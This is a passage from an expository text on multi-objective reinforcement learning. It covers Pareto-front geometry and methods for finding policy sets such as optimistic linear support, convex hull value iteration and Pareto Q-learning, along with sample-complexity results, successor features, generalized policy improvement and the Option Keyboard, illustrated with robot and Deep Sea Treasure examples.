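The left side counts visits to $s'$, and the right side adds the runs that start there to the arrivals from the step before. Every memoryless policy produces a table of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations, and every such table comes from the memoryless policy that picks actions in proportion to their entries. The conditions are linear, so the possible tables form a polytope. A policy's return vector is the sum of the reward vectors $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$, each multiplied by $x(s,a)$. The set of return vectors is therefore a linear projection of the table polytope, so it is also a polytope.

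There are $|S|$ equations, so a corner of the table polytope has at most $|S|$ non-zero entries. If the process can start in any state, every state needs at least one non-zero entry, so each has exactly one. The corner therefore gives one action per state, which is a deterministic policy. Along an edge, one more entry can be non-zero, so the agent chooses randomly between two actions in a single state. The policies at the two ends of the edge differ only in that state.

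The projection nearly always preserves this. Li and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners of the set of return vectors "almost surely" belong to deterministic policies that differ in the action taken in one state, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible transition probabilities and rewards. In their proof, randomising between two policies' actions traces a straight line of return vectors if the policies differ in one state, but almost always a curve if they differ in several, and a curve cannot be an edge. Exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as changes in two different states that push the return vector in the same direction. This practically never happens with random numbers, but it can in hand-built problems with many equal rewards.

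Weighted sums can find every point on a front of this shape. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the standard argument. If the set of achievable return vectors is convex, then for any Pareto-optimal vector in it, the vectors that are better on every objective form a second convex set, which contains no achievable vector. A flat surface therefore separates the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to it gives weights for which the Pareto-optimal vector is best. The paper also warns that solving the problem for even one weighting can become very hard if the transition probabilities differ between scenarios, as in the rescue team's disaster area.

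### Searching along the Pareto front

Li and colleagues use the one-state property in an algorithm that solves a weighted problem only once, then moves from corner to corner. The delivery robot can illustrate this if its five policies differ only in the action they choose in one particular state.

The search starts by solving the problem for an arbitrary weighting with all weights positive. With a weight of 0.4 on speed, this gives policy B, which goes into a queue. The algorithm takes B out and evaluates all its neighbours, the deterministic policies that differ from it in one state. There are $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, which in this example are A, C, D and E. The algorithm discards any neighbour that another neighbour dominates. Here it discards none, because only B dominates E, and B is not one of the neighbours.

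Next the algorithm computes the convex hull of B and the remaining neighbours, which is the smallest convex shape that contains their return vectors, and checks which of the faces that meet at B belong to the Pareto front. With two objectives the faces are edges, and the two at B lead to A and to D. After rescaling, the outward perpendicular is (0.5, 0.5) for the edge from B to A and (0.3, 0.7) for the edge from B to D. All the entries are positive, so both edges are on the front, and A and D join the queue. When the algorithm processes A and D, it finds that each has an edge back to B and another edge whose outward perpendicular has negative entries. It drops those other edges, the queue empties, and the search ends with A, B, D and the bent line through them.

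The perpendiculars are weight vectors, and each one is the weighting at which the two policies at the ends of its edge tie.

With three or more objectives, drawing lines between neighbours is no longer enough. Li and colleagues found a problem with only four states, three actions and three objectives in which one corner of the front lies on a single edge of the front and on none of its two-dimensional faces. Their algorithm therefore tests the largest faces first and, when a face is not on the front, tests its edges. A face is on the front exactly when some non-negative combination of the normal vectors of the facets that meet in it has only positive entries, which a small linear program can check. They also prove that the front's edges connect all its corners, so the search cannot miss any. A corner without such an edge would dominate every other point and so be the whole front.

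In tests with five and eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives, the algorithm found the complete front every time. The comparison method, which computed the hull of all non-dominated deterministic policies, soon became impractical because even eight states and seven actions allow 5.8 million deterministic policies.

These problems are tiny, however. The algorithm saves time by evaluating given policies instead of solving weighted problems in full, and it needs $|S|(|A|-1)$ evaluations at every corner. That is 48 with eight states and seven actions, but 9,000 with 1,000 states and ten actions. Solving one more weighted problem might well be faster at that size. The algorithm also needs an exact model. Li and colleagues leave to future work what happens when evaluation errors shift the estimated front.

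### Average costs and nonlinear users

In April 2026 Luo and Pappas extended the geometry to agents that minimise long-run average costs, in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. They assume that under every memoryless policy the process settles into a single recurring group of states, so the starting state doesn't affect the long-run average. The table then lists the share of time spent on each state-action pair. Counting its non-zero entries again shows that corners correspond to deterministic policies, and edges to policies that choose randomly between two actions in one state.

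They also give a formula for how often the agent should take each policy's action when it randomises between two neighbouring policies. Suppose the policies differ in one state, and the process returns to that state every 10 steps on average under the first and every 30 under the second. To reach the midpoint of the edge between them, the agent has to take the first policy's action on 75 percent of its visits to that state, because the cycles that follow that action are a third as long on average.

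The edges and faces matter for users whose utility is not a weighted sum. For a weighted sum, the points of equal value lie on a flat surface. If that surface touches the middle of a flat face of the front, it lies along the whole face, so a corner is just as good. A nonlinear utility has curved surfaces of equal value, which can touch the inside of a face without reaching any corner. This is why the customer who wanted the robot's smaller score to be as high as possible did best with a mixture of B and D. Luo and Pappas prove that if the user always prefers a lower cost on one objective when the others stay the same, the best policy lies on the front and is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies, where $K$ is the number of objectives. The result concerns the utility of the averages, so it does not apply to a user who cares about each run separately.

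Luo and Pappas use the example of a sensor that reports on a moving system over an unreliable radio link. The two quantities to minimise are the receiver's average estimation error and how often the sensor transmits. Every corner of the front is a threshold policy, which transmits once a certain time has passed since the last successful update. Each threshold has only two relevant neighbours, so they could trace the front without solving any decision problem.

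They also show that many different weightings favour the same policy. When 30 percent of transmissions got through, a single threshold was best for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1. They then replaced the constant penalty with one that rises steeply around a transmission rate of 60 percent, as it might if heavy use wore out the hardware. The best policy was then partway along an edge, where no constant penalty would have made it the only best choice.

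### Choosing which weights to try

Optimistic linear support is an older and more widely used algorithm. It repeatedly solves single-objective problems, so it can use any ordinary solver that reports a policy's whole return vector instead of only its weighted value. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in terms of the best value that the policies found so far can offer at each weighting,

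$$V_S(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\mathbf{V} \in S} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}.$$

Each return vector in the set $S$ contributes a line or plane, and $V_S$ is the highest of these at each weight, so it is convex and made of flat pieces. The corner weights are where two or more pieces meet.

The algorithm keeps a queue of weights to try, starting with the extreme weights, each of which puts all the weight on one objective. After each solution, it checks whether the new return vector beats every vector in the current set at some weighting. If so, it adds the vector, removes any that are no longer best at any weighting, deletes obsolete corner weights from the queue and computes new ones. Each new corner weight gets a priority equal to the largest improvement still possible there. The algorithm always tries the weight with the highest priority next, and stops when the queue is empty.

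On the robot example it needs five solutions.

| Weight on speed | Best value so far | Optimistic bound | Solver returns | New corner weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | D, worth 10 | none |
| 1 | 1 | none | A, worth 14 | 9/22 |
| 9/22 | 6.32 | 11.64 | B, worth 7.41 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.42 | A or B, worth 7.5 | none |
| 0.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 | B or D, worth 7.3 | none |

The first corner is at weight 9/22, where D's line $10 - 9w$ crosses A's line $1 + 13w$. The first two solutions set the bound there, because a policy with a speed score above 14 would have beaten A at weight 1, and one with an energy score above 10 would have beaten D at weight 0. No policy can therefore do better than (14, 10), which is worth 11.64 at this corner. The third solution adds another such limit, which lowers the later bounds. The possible gain is then about 0.92 at weight 0.5 and 0.8 at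 weight 0.3, so the algorithm tries 0.5 first. It finds no improvement at either corner and stops with three policies.

Checking only the corners is enough. Between two neighbouring corners, $V_S$ is a straight line and the best value over all policies is convex, so the gap between $V_S$ and the best value is largest at one of the corners. If there is no gap at the corners, there is none anywhere. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that this kind of corner-weight search ends after finitely many steps with a convex coverage set, because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many possible corners. The proof assumes that the solver always returns an optimal policy.

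With two objectives and barring ties, a set of $N$ policies costs $2N-1$ solutions: one to find each policy and one to confirm each of the $N-1$ corners between them. Trying weights 0.1 apart would take 11 solutions to find the same three policies for the robot, and would give no assurance that a fourth was not hiding between two of the weights. The designer can also settle for less by setting a threshold and ignoring corners whose possible gain is below it. With a threshold of 1, the robot search would stop after three solutions, with a guarantee that no customer can lose more than about 0.92. (In fact nobody would lose anything.)

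Li and colleagues compared their search with optimistic linear support on problems with four objectives and five or eight states. Both methods were fast on the smallest problems, but the running time of optimistic linear support rose steeply with the number of states and actions, because it plans again for every weight and compares each new corner with the earlier ones. However, optimistic linear support doesn't require information about which policies are neighbours, so it can work with a solver that learns by trial and error.

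Mossalam and colleagues used that freedom to combine it with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-run value of each action. They changed the network to output a value for every action on every objective. Because neighbouring weights tend to have similar best policies, they also tried starting each network from a copy of the one trained for the nearest weight.

One test used a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose ten treasures were adjusted so that each was best for some weighting. Networks trained from scratch had the largest average errors over five runs. Copying a whole network could hurt learning when that network was already optimal for the new weight, and copying everything but the last layer worked better. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same loop to operating a power grid.

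The guarantee no longer holds with this solver. Because it isn't known how far a trained network is from optimal, Mossalam and colleagues compute the bound as if every earlier result were optimal, and call it a heuristic for ordering the queue. A suboptimal result can also end the search too early. If training at weight 9/22 got stuck and returned D instead of B, the algorithm would find no improvement, delete the corner and stop with two policies, with no sign in the output that B was missing.

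Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm searches for the same kind of set when rewards are uncertain. SFOLS, by Alegre and colleagues, adapts optimistic linear support, including its use of corner weights, to successor features.

### Earlier methods that stored sets of values

The first algorithms for finding many policies rewrote the Bellman equation so that every state and action had a set of vectors instead of one number. They did not call a solver repeatedly. D. J. White published a dynamic programming method of this kind in 1982. It works backwards from later states to earlier ones and keeps every vector that no other vector dominates.

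Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, kept only the vectors that are best for some weighting. Their motivating example is a maze in which guinea pigs with different tastes can run to one of four stashes of hay and carrot, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The fourth stash is Pareto-optimal, but no guinea pig that judges by a weighted sum should ever go there. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, repeats the update

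$$\mathring{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathrm{hull} \bigcup_{a'} \mathring{Q}(s',a')\right],$$

where $\mathring{Q}(s,a)$ is the set of corner vectors for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In words, the agent pools the vectors available after the next step, throws away those that are never best, discounts the rest and adds the immediate reward. Barrett and Narayanan prove correctness by fixing any weight vector and showing that the update then reduces to ordinary value iteration for that weighting. One run therefore does the work of infinitely many, and also reveals which weightings lead to different behavior.

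The method was tested on a grid where an agent fetches two resources and has a 10 percent chance of being attacked on each of two enemy squares. Six policies were enough to include an optimal one for every non-negative weighting of the objectives. They ranged from avoiding both enemies and fetching one resource to walking through both enemy squares and fetching both resources.

Hull operations make each update slow. Naively adding two hulls with $n$ points each can take time proportional to $n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ for $d$ objectives. With ten points per hull, that factor is 10,000 for four objectives and a million for six. Barrett and Narayanan considered this acceptable up to about five objectives, and noted that few problems of the time had more. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) later used convex hulls in tree-search planning.

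Convex hull value iteration misses policies like C by design. Pareto Q-learning, introduced in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014), aims to find those too, and it learns while acting instead of starting from a model. An ordinary Q-learning agent moves its old estimate slightly towards each new one, but with sets it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one. For each state and action, Pareto Q-learning therefore stores a running average of the immediate reward separately from the set of non-dominated vectors for the rewards that may follow. It adds the two only when it needs the total.

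The agent also has to choose actions while it learns, but a set of vectors has no obvious maximum. Van Moffaert and Nowé tested rating each action's set by the hypervolume it covers, by how many non-dominated vectors it contributes, or by whether it contributes any.

Pareto Q-learning targets a larger set of policies than the other methods because its set includes deterministic policies with memory. The number of such policies can grow exponentially when the discount factor is high and the process never ends.

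The methods differ as follows in what they require and what they promise in return.

| Method | Requirements | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| Search along the front (Li and colleagues) | Exact finite model, any state a possible start, no exact coincidences | The whole Pareto front, including randomised policies |
| Optimistic linear support | A solver that is optimal for any single weighting | A convex coverage set, or one within a chosen threshold |
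| Convex hull value iteration (Barrett and Narayanan) | Exact finite model | A best policy for every weighting from every state |
| Pareto Q-learning (Van Moffaert and Nowé) | Separate episodes, every state-action pair sampled often enough | All Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, including those with memory |

### How large the set can become

A deterministic Pareto front can be much larger than a convex coverage set. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and at each one collects points on either of two objectives, with 1 point available at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and so on up to 512. The 1,024 deterministic policies all split the same 1,023 points differently, so all of them are Pareto-optimal. Just two of them form a convex coverage set, the one that always collects points on the first objective and the one that always collects points on the second.

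Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination*, used this difference in problems where many agents must make a joint decision. Their methods handled far more agents than an existing method for the Pareto front. Linear support was the faster of their two main approaches for small and medium numbers of objectives, and it could produce an approximate set in a fraction of the time needed for an exact one.

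With many objectives, even the convex coverage set can be very large. Suppose each of the ten steps has its own pair of objectives, 20 in all. For every policy there is a weighting that favours exactly the objectives it collects, so the set must contain all 1,024 policies. Each additional step adds two objectives and doubles the set. Barrett and Narayanan note that in the worst case every one of the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies is best for some weighting. No algorithm that lists the policies can be fast on such a problem.

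But the list is unnecessary in this example. Given a weighting, the best policy collects the heavier objective of each pair. An agent that knows how its environment works can wait for the preference and then compute the policy. Beforehand, it must gather enough data to get the policy right for any preference.

### How much data an unknown preference costs

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) gave an early answer in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, using self-driving cars as their example. Some passengers want a smooth ride and others enjoy fast acceleration, and the developers cannot know who will get in next. The car has a finite number $S$ of possible states, with $A$ actions in each. The rewards for the $m$ objectives are known, so only the transition probabilities have to be learned.

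In their first setting an adversary chooses a new weight vector before each of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Regret is the total shortfall compared with an agent that uses the best policy for each weight vector in turn. Any single fixed policy can suffer regret proportional to $K$. Wu and colleagues keep a running estimate of the transition probabilities and add a bonus to the value of actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus is large enough that the agent never underestimates the best achievable value, whatever the weights, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their best version has regret of at most about

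$$\sqrt{\min\{m,S\}\, H^2 S A K},$$

so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero even if the passengers are as awkward as possible.

The second setting is closer to preparing a set of policies. The agent explores without any preference and must afterwards produce a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for any weights it is given. Wu and colleagues proved that about $\min\{m,S\}\,H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. This bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives $m$ until $m$ reaches the number of states $S$. They also presented a lower bound with the same dependence on $m$, which seemed to show that this growth was unavoidable.

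In November 2026 Wang, in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, found a flaw in that lower bound. When the weights sum to 1, all the actions in its construction are within $2\varepsilon/m$ of each other in value, so a key lemma fails as stated. Wang's own results are for a learner with a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. The number of samples needed to serve every weighting is, up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities,

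$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S, \log(em)\}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last factor is 1 for a single objective, about 1.7 for two, 4 for 20 and 7.9 for 1,000, provided there are at least as many states as objectives. Wang proves that this many samples are enough and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer in the worst case, even if it picks its samples adaptively. The guarantee covers all weightings and all starting states at once, so a user may look at the results before choosing the weights.

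The learner samples every state-action pair equally often and builds an estimated model. When a preference arrives, it rounds the weighted reward to the nearest member of a finite collection and plans for that reward in the estimated model. The collection can be small because every weighted mixture of the original rewards is close to a plain average of a limited number of them, with repeats allowed. For example, with 64 states and five actions, an average of 358 rewards can come within 0.1 of any mixture on every state-action pair, whether there are 20 objectives or a million. The number of such averages grows as a fixed power of $m$, and the amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of that number. But applying the statistical guarantee separately to each reward in the finest collection would multiply the data needed by about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wang avoids this by moving from coarse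 to fine approximations, since similar rewards have similar values and can share data.

The two papers' sample counts are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues count whole episodes, and their agent must reach a state to learn about it, whereas Wang counts single queries to a simulator. The formulas also describe only how the counts grow, not the actual number of samples needed. Wang's sufficient number of samples includes a constant of about a million. The theorem does establish that, with a simulator, the data requirement can stay modest even when the number of potentially optimal policies grows very large. In the 20-objective example, going from one objective to 20 raises that last factor from 1 to about 4, while the number of policies needed rises from one to 1,024.

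Wang describes the rule as an implicit convex coverage set because it produces a near-optimal policy for any weighting without listing the policies. The rule computes each policy only when one is requested, and Wang's theorem does not count that computation. This may not matter for a delivery robot with a fast planner. But the rescue team must train for a plan before carrying it out, so a rule that produces a new plan on the morning of the disaster would not help them.

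## Combining stored policies to serve a new reward

Wang's rule stores no policies and plans from scratch for each preference, while a convex coverage set holds a best policy for every weighting. A third approach is to store a few policies and combine them, state by state, once the preference is known. The combined policy can be better than any of the stored ones. If the agent has kept the right information about each stored policy, combining them takes some multiplications and comparisons, with no further training.

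The idea comes from research on transfer, or how an agent can reuse what it learned on one task in another. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) considers tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards.

### What the agent stores

The return vector of a policy gives its expected totals from the start. To combine policies, the agent needs such a vector for every state $s$ and first action $a$:

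$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right].$$

These are the successor features in full. Each entry is the discounted total of one feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. As with return vectors, a dot product with the weights gives the value:

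$$Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation of their own,

$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right],$$

in which the features take the place of the reward. Any standard method for estimating values can therefore learn them. They generalize the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which predicts how often the agent will visit each state. If nobody states the new weights but the agent can observe some rewards, it can estimate the weights by fitting those rewards to the features, which is an ordinary regression problem.

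A dot product evaluates a policy but does not improve it, so successor features alone do not yield the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* lists this as one of their limits. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrates the problem with two tasks whose best policies differ in a single state. The successor features of the two policies already differ one state earlier, where both policies take the same action, because successor features depend on everything the agent does later. The paper also suggests that an earlier success with transferred successor features involved reward changes too small to drastically alter the best policy.

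### Choosing once or choosing in every state

The simplest way to use a library is the set-max policy. The agent computes each stored policy's value from the start, picks the highest and follows that policy throughout. Generalized policy improvement chooses again in every state:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a} \max_{i} Q^{\pi_i}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a).$$

To see the difference, suppose a robot crosses a street and then a bridge, where its trip ends. In each place it can drive fast or carefully, and it receives one score for speed and one for energy saving, with no discounting. On the street, driving fast earns (4, 0) and driving carefully earns (0, 2). On the bridge, driving fast earns (2, 0) and driving carefully earns (0, 4). The library holds two policies, Fast, which always drives fast, and Careful, which always drives carefully. A new customer weighs the two scores equally.

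| Place and action | Totals if the robot then follows Fast | Totals if the robot then follows Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Street, fast | (6, 0), worth 3 | (4, 4), worth 4 |
| Street, carefully | (2, 2), worth 2 | (0, 6), worth 3 |
| Bridge, fast | (2, 0), worth 1 | (2, 0), worth 1 |
| Bridge, carefully | (0, 4), worth 2 | (0, 4), worth 2 |

Fast and Careful are each worth 3 from the start, so the set-max policy is also worth 3. Under generalized policy improvement, the agent drives fast on the street, where the highest entry is 4, and carefully on the bridge, where the highest entry is 2. The trip earns (4, 4), which is worth 4, the best possible value. The entry of 4 on the street is Careful's value for driving fast, an action Careful never takes. An agent that had recorded only what each policy achieves from the start could not have found this combination.

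Barreto, Dabney and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than any stored policy, from any state and after any first action. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest value of action $a$ in state $s$ under any stored policy. The agent can get that value by taking the action and then following one particular stored policy. Suppose it instead uses generalized policy improvement to choose its next action before committing to a stored policy. It then picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$ in the next state, which is worth at least as much as the action any stored policy would choose there, so waiting one step cannot lower the expected total. The same argument applies to waiting any finite number of steps. Discounting shrinks the contribution of later rewards toward zero as the wait grows, so an agent that never commits also gets at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$.

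Zahavy and colleagues use this theorem to show that generalized policy improvement does at least as well as the set-max policy for every weight vector. When no stored policy is best in every state, the combined policy does strictly better than each of them from at least one state. That state may not be the starting state, so a customer may still see no gain.

Combining stored policies has little use beyond the first round if the reward is fixed. If the agent added the combined policy to its library, that policy would match or beat all the others in every state, so the agent could discard them. When the reward changes, the old policies become useful again, but the agent needs their values under the new reward. Estimating these by ordinary training would hardly be worthwhile, since the agent could use the same effort to learn a new policy. Successor features let the agent calculate them with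 almost no extra computation.

### How much recombining can save

Successor features can greatly reduce the number of policies an agent must store when its actions have little effect on later steps. In the earlier example, an agent takes ten steps and chooses at each between two objectives that are available only at that step. Its convex coverage set needs 1,024 policies, but with successor features the agent needs only one. Whichever policy it stores, the expected future totals are the same for both actions, because neither affects what is available later. These totals cancel when the actions are compared, so generalized policy improvement always collects the objective with the larger weight, which is optimal.

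The method does worse when a gain depends on several unusual actions in a row. Suppose the robot can also turn from the street into a side street. The turn earns nothing. In the side street, the robot picks one of the rewards (5.5, 0), (0, 5.5) and (5, 5), and the trip ends. Fast is still the best policy for a customer who cares only about speed, since it earns 6 on the main route, but in the side street it would take (5.5, 0). Careful is still best for a customer who cares only about energy, and would take (0, 5.5) there.

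At equal weights, the best plan is now to turn into the side street and take (5, 5), worth 5. But following either stored policy after the turn yields only 2.75, so generalized policy improvement stays on the main route and earns 4. It would pick (5, 5) if it were already in the side street. The better plan requires departing from both stored policies twice in a row, and the rule accounts for only one departure at a time.

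Barreto, Dabney and colleagues also limit how far the combination can fall short of the best policy for the new weights. If each stored policy $\pi_j$ is optimal for its own weight vector $\mathbf{w}_j$, and every estimated action value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then

$$Q^*_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) \leq \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert + \epsilon\right),$$

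where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. The theorem makes precise the intuition that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one. A designer could in principle spread trained weights over the whole range and obtain a guarantee for all of it.

The bound is usually too loose to predict the actual loss, though. One of their experiments used a map of four rooms with 12 objects in three classes. Each class had a value between −1 and 1, and reaching a goal earned 1. The discount factor was 0.95, so the multiplier in front of the bracket is 40. Even with exact estimates and a trained weight vector only 0.2 from the new one, the theorem allows a loss of 8, which is more than half of the most reward an agent could collect on the map.

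The actual results were much better than that. The object values changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in a row. An agent using successor features and generalized policy improvement earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies while exploring. That method in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Agents that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks performed well sooner than one with the exact features, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave a denser training signal. But this experiment provides little evidence about small libraries, since the agents kept a set of successor features for every task they met.

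In a second experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach 12 targets but could train on only four. Whenever the agent trained on one target, its performance improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on. The designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as features, which gave the agent what it needed to describe the test tasks.

### Choosing which policies to train

These theorems assume that the library of policies already exists. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) ask which policies it should contain. They can build the library with an algorithm for convex coverage sets because successor features and multi-objective values are the same quantity.

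If the stored policies form a convex coverage set, generalized policy improvement is provably optimal for every weighting, with no further training. Such a set contains an optimal policy for any new weights, so the set-max policy is already optimal, and generalized policy improvement is never worse than the set-max policy. The agent therefore doesn't need to combine policies when the set is complete, and the choice between set-max and generalized policy improvement matters only while the set is incomplete.

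For an incomplete set, let $\epsilon_1$ be the largest amount by which the best stored policy falls short of the optimum at any weighting. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the loss under generalized policy improvement is at most

$$\min\left\{\epsilon_1,\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max} \max_{\mathbf{w}} \min_i \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_i \rVert\right\}.$$

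The first term is the set's own gap, and the second depends on how far a new weight vector can be from the nearest trained one. In the side-street example, the set's gap is 2, since the optimum is 5 and each stored policy is worth 3, but the actual loss is 1.

The second term, the distance term, adds less than it seems to. Its proof uses only the stored policy with the nearest weights, so the same limit applies to the set-max policy, and the set's true gap can never exceed it. The distance term helps a designer who knows which weights the agent trained on but has not been able to measure the gap. Neither term measures the gain from recombining policies, which has to be determined by experiment.

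The SFOLS algorithm always trains next on the corner weight with the largest possible improvement, as optimistic linear support does. Its main change is to store successor features for every state and action, not just a return vector from the start state. The version for small problems initializes a new policy's successor features by copying them from the stored policy that does best on the new weights. The agent also acts by generalized policy improvement while it trains, so earlier policies guide the learning of later ones. If each round produces a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal, the finished set is within $\epsilon$ of complete.

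Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva tested the algorithm on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten treasures, each best for some weighting. After three rounds the library held three policies, and generalized policy improvement over them recovered all ten optimal outcomes. Three were probably enough because a stored policy specifies an action for every cell, including cells it never visits from the starting position. For example, a policy trained with a high weight on saving time would dive for a nearby treasure from halfway across the map, so other policies can bring the submarine to a point where that behavior is useful.

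The stored policies alone did not cover all ten outcomes until round 13. SFOLS prioritizes by what the set-max policy can achieve, so it kept training policies that the agent could already reproduce. The designer of a new application would not know after three rounds that the library was sufficient. Deep Sea Treasure is also an easy case, with a small grid and no randomness.

Recombining policies also had a clear benefit with neural networks. In a robot-arm task with four targets, generalized policy improvement significantly outperformed the set-max policy until the fifth round, when SFOLS had solved the problem. Choosing weights at random had not matched that result after three times as many rounds. In another test, the weights changed without warning every 10,000 steps, and the combined policies matched or outperformed every alternative. A network that had to relearn its values after each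 change had difficulty adapting.

The main obstacle to larger problems is the number of corner weights, which generally grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva point out that if every state had its own feature, SFOLS would find a set of skills sufficient for any reward on the states. Researchers on unsupervised skill learning had left this problem open. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva add that this may be hard in practice, because there would be as many features as states.

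### Letting the weights change from state to state

Generalized policy improvement uses the customer's weights in every state. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) removes that restriction. It compares basic skills to the keys of a piano and combinations of them to chords. A second policy, the meta-policy, selects a weight vector $\omega(s)$ in each state, and the agent takes the action that generalized policy improvement would choose for those weights:

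$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot \omega(s).$$

If the meta-policy always returns the customer's own weights, this is ordinary generalized policy improvement. Letting it return other weights solves the side-street problem. If it outputs (−1, −0.1) on the street, the highest rating is −4.4 for driving fast, −0.6 for driving carefully and −0.55 for turning, so the robot turns. In the side street the meta-policy outputs equal weights, and the robot takes (5, 5). The weights on the street only steer the robot, since no customer dislikes both speed and energy saving. The meta-policy learns which weights to output to get a high return under the customer's real weights.

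The Fast and Careful policies can therefore do the work of three, since a convex coverage set for this problem must include the detour as well. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, address the question of which base policies make this possible in general. Their algorithm, the Option Keyboard Basis, begins with one policy, for instance one trained for equal weights, and then repeats four steps:

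1. Train the meta-policy on the corner weights of the outcomes that it can currently produce.
2. At each corner weight, look for an action that would do better than what the meta-policy chooses.
3. If such actions exist, pick one of the weights where they occur, train a new base policy for it and add that policy to the library.
4. Remove base policies that are no longer needed for any weighting, and stop when step 2 finds nothing.

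The second step relies on a theorem. If the meta-policy has finished training and some action still has a higher value than the one it chooses, then no weighting of the current base policies can produce the optimal policy. The algorithm therefore adds a policy only when the existing ones are insufficient.

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues prove that the final library is no larger than the convex coverage set and that the meta-policy is optimal for every weighted sum. The library can be just as large as that set. For example, if the environment consists of separate corridors and each weighting favours a different one, the agent needs a base policy for each corridor. The proof assumes that every base policy is optimal and that training finds an optimal meta-policy whenever one exists. In their experiments, they only approximate these conditions, because they estimate the test in step 2 from a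 sample of past experience and stop training on corner weights after five rounds.

The experiments used four environments and 15 random seeds per method. Half of the interactions in each round went to the meta-policy, so the base policies had half as much training data as those of SFOLS.

| Environment | Features | Interactions per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecart | 3: two kinds of ore, fuel | 25,000 | Near-optimal with two or three base policies |
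| Highway | 3: speed, driving in the right-hand lane, lane changes | 100,000 | Better than SFOLS and than choosing weights at random |
| Robot arm moving a block | 2, 4, 6 or 8: distances to targets | 50,000 | Lead over SFOLS grew with the number of features |
| Item collection | 2: kinds of item | 50,000 | Solved a task whose reward is not a weighted sum |

The benefit of choosing base policies carefully varied by task. A version that picked its training weights at random did well on Minecart but clearly worse on Highway. In the robot-arm task, its disadvantage shrank as the number of features rose. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues attribute this to the meta-policy, which can express more when it has more features to weigh. If that is right, learning how to combine the policies may contribute more to the method's advantage in problems with many features than choosing which policies to train.

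In one trace from the Highway task, the customer wanted to drive fast and stay in the right-hand lane. That lane was occupied for the first ten steps, and the agent followed a base policy that accelerated. It then moved right and switched to a policy trained for the right-hand lane, and at step 20 it returned to the first policy to pick up speed. The weights hardly changed during the first ten steps, although the agent alternated between steering, accelerating and doing nothing. This supports the claim that a meta-policy can be easier to learn than a policy over the original actions.

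The item-collection task tested rewards that are not weighted sums. An agent had to collect all five items of one kind before touching any of the other kind. The keyboard solved the task and learned faster than a rival method that stores one policy per feature, while a network trained from scratch failed. A theorem shows that the keyboard can represent the optimal policy if the best action in every state matches the action of some policy that is optimal for some weights. The agent still has to train a new meta-policy for such a task, but the stored policies speed up the learning.

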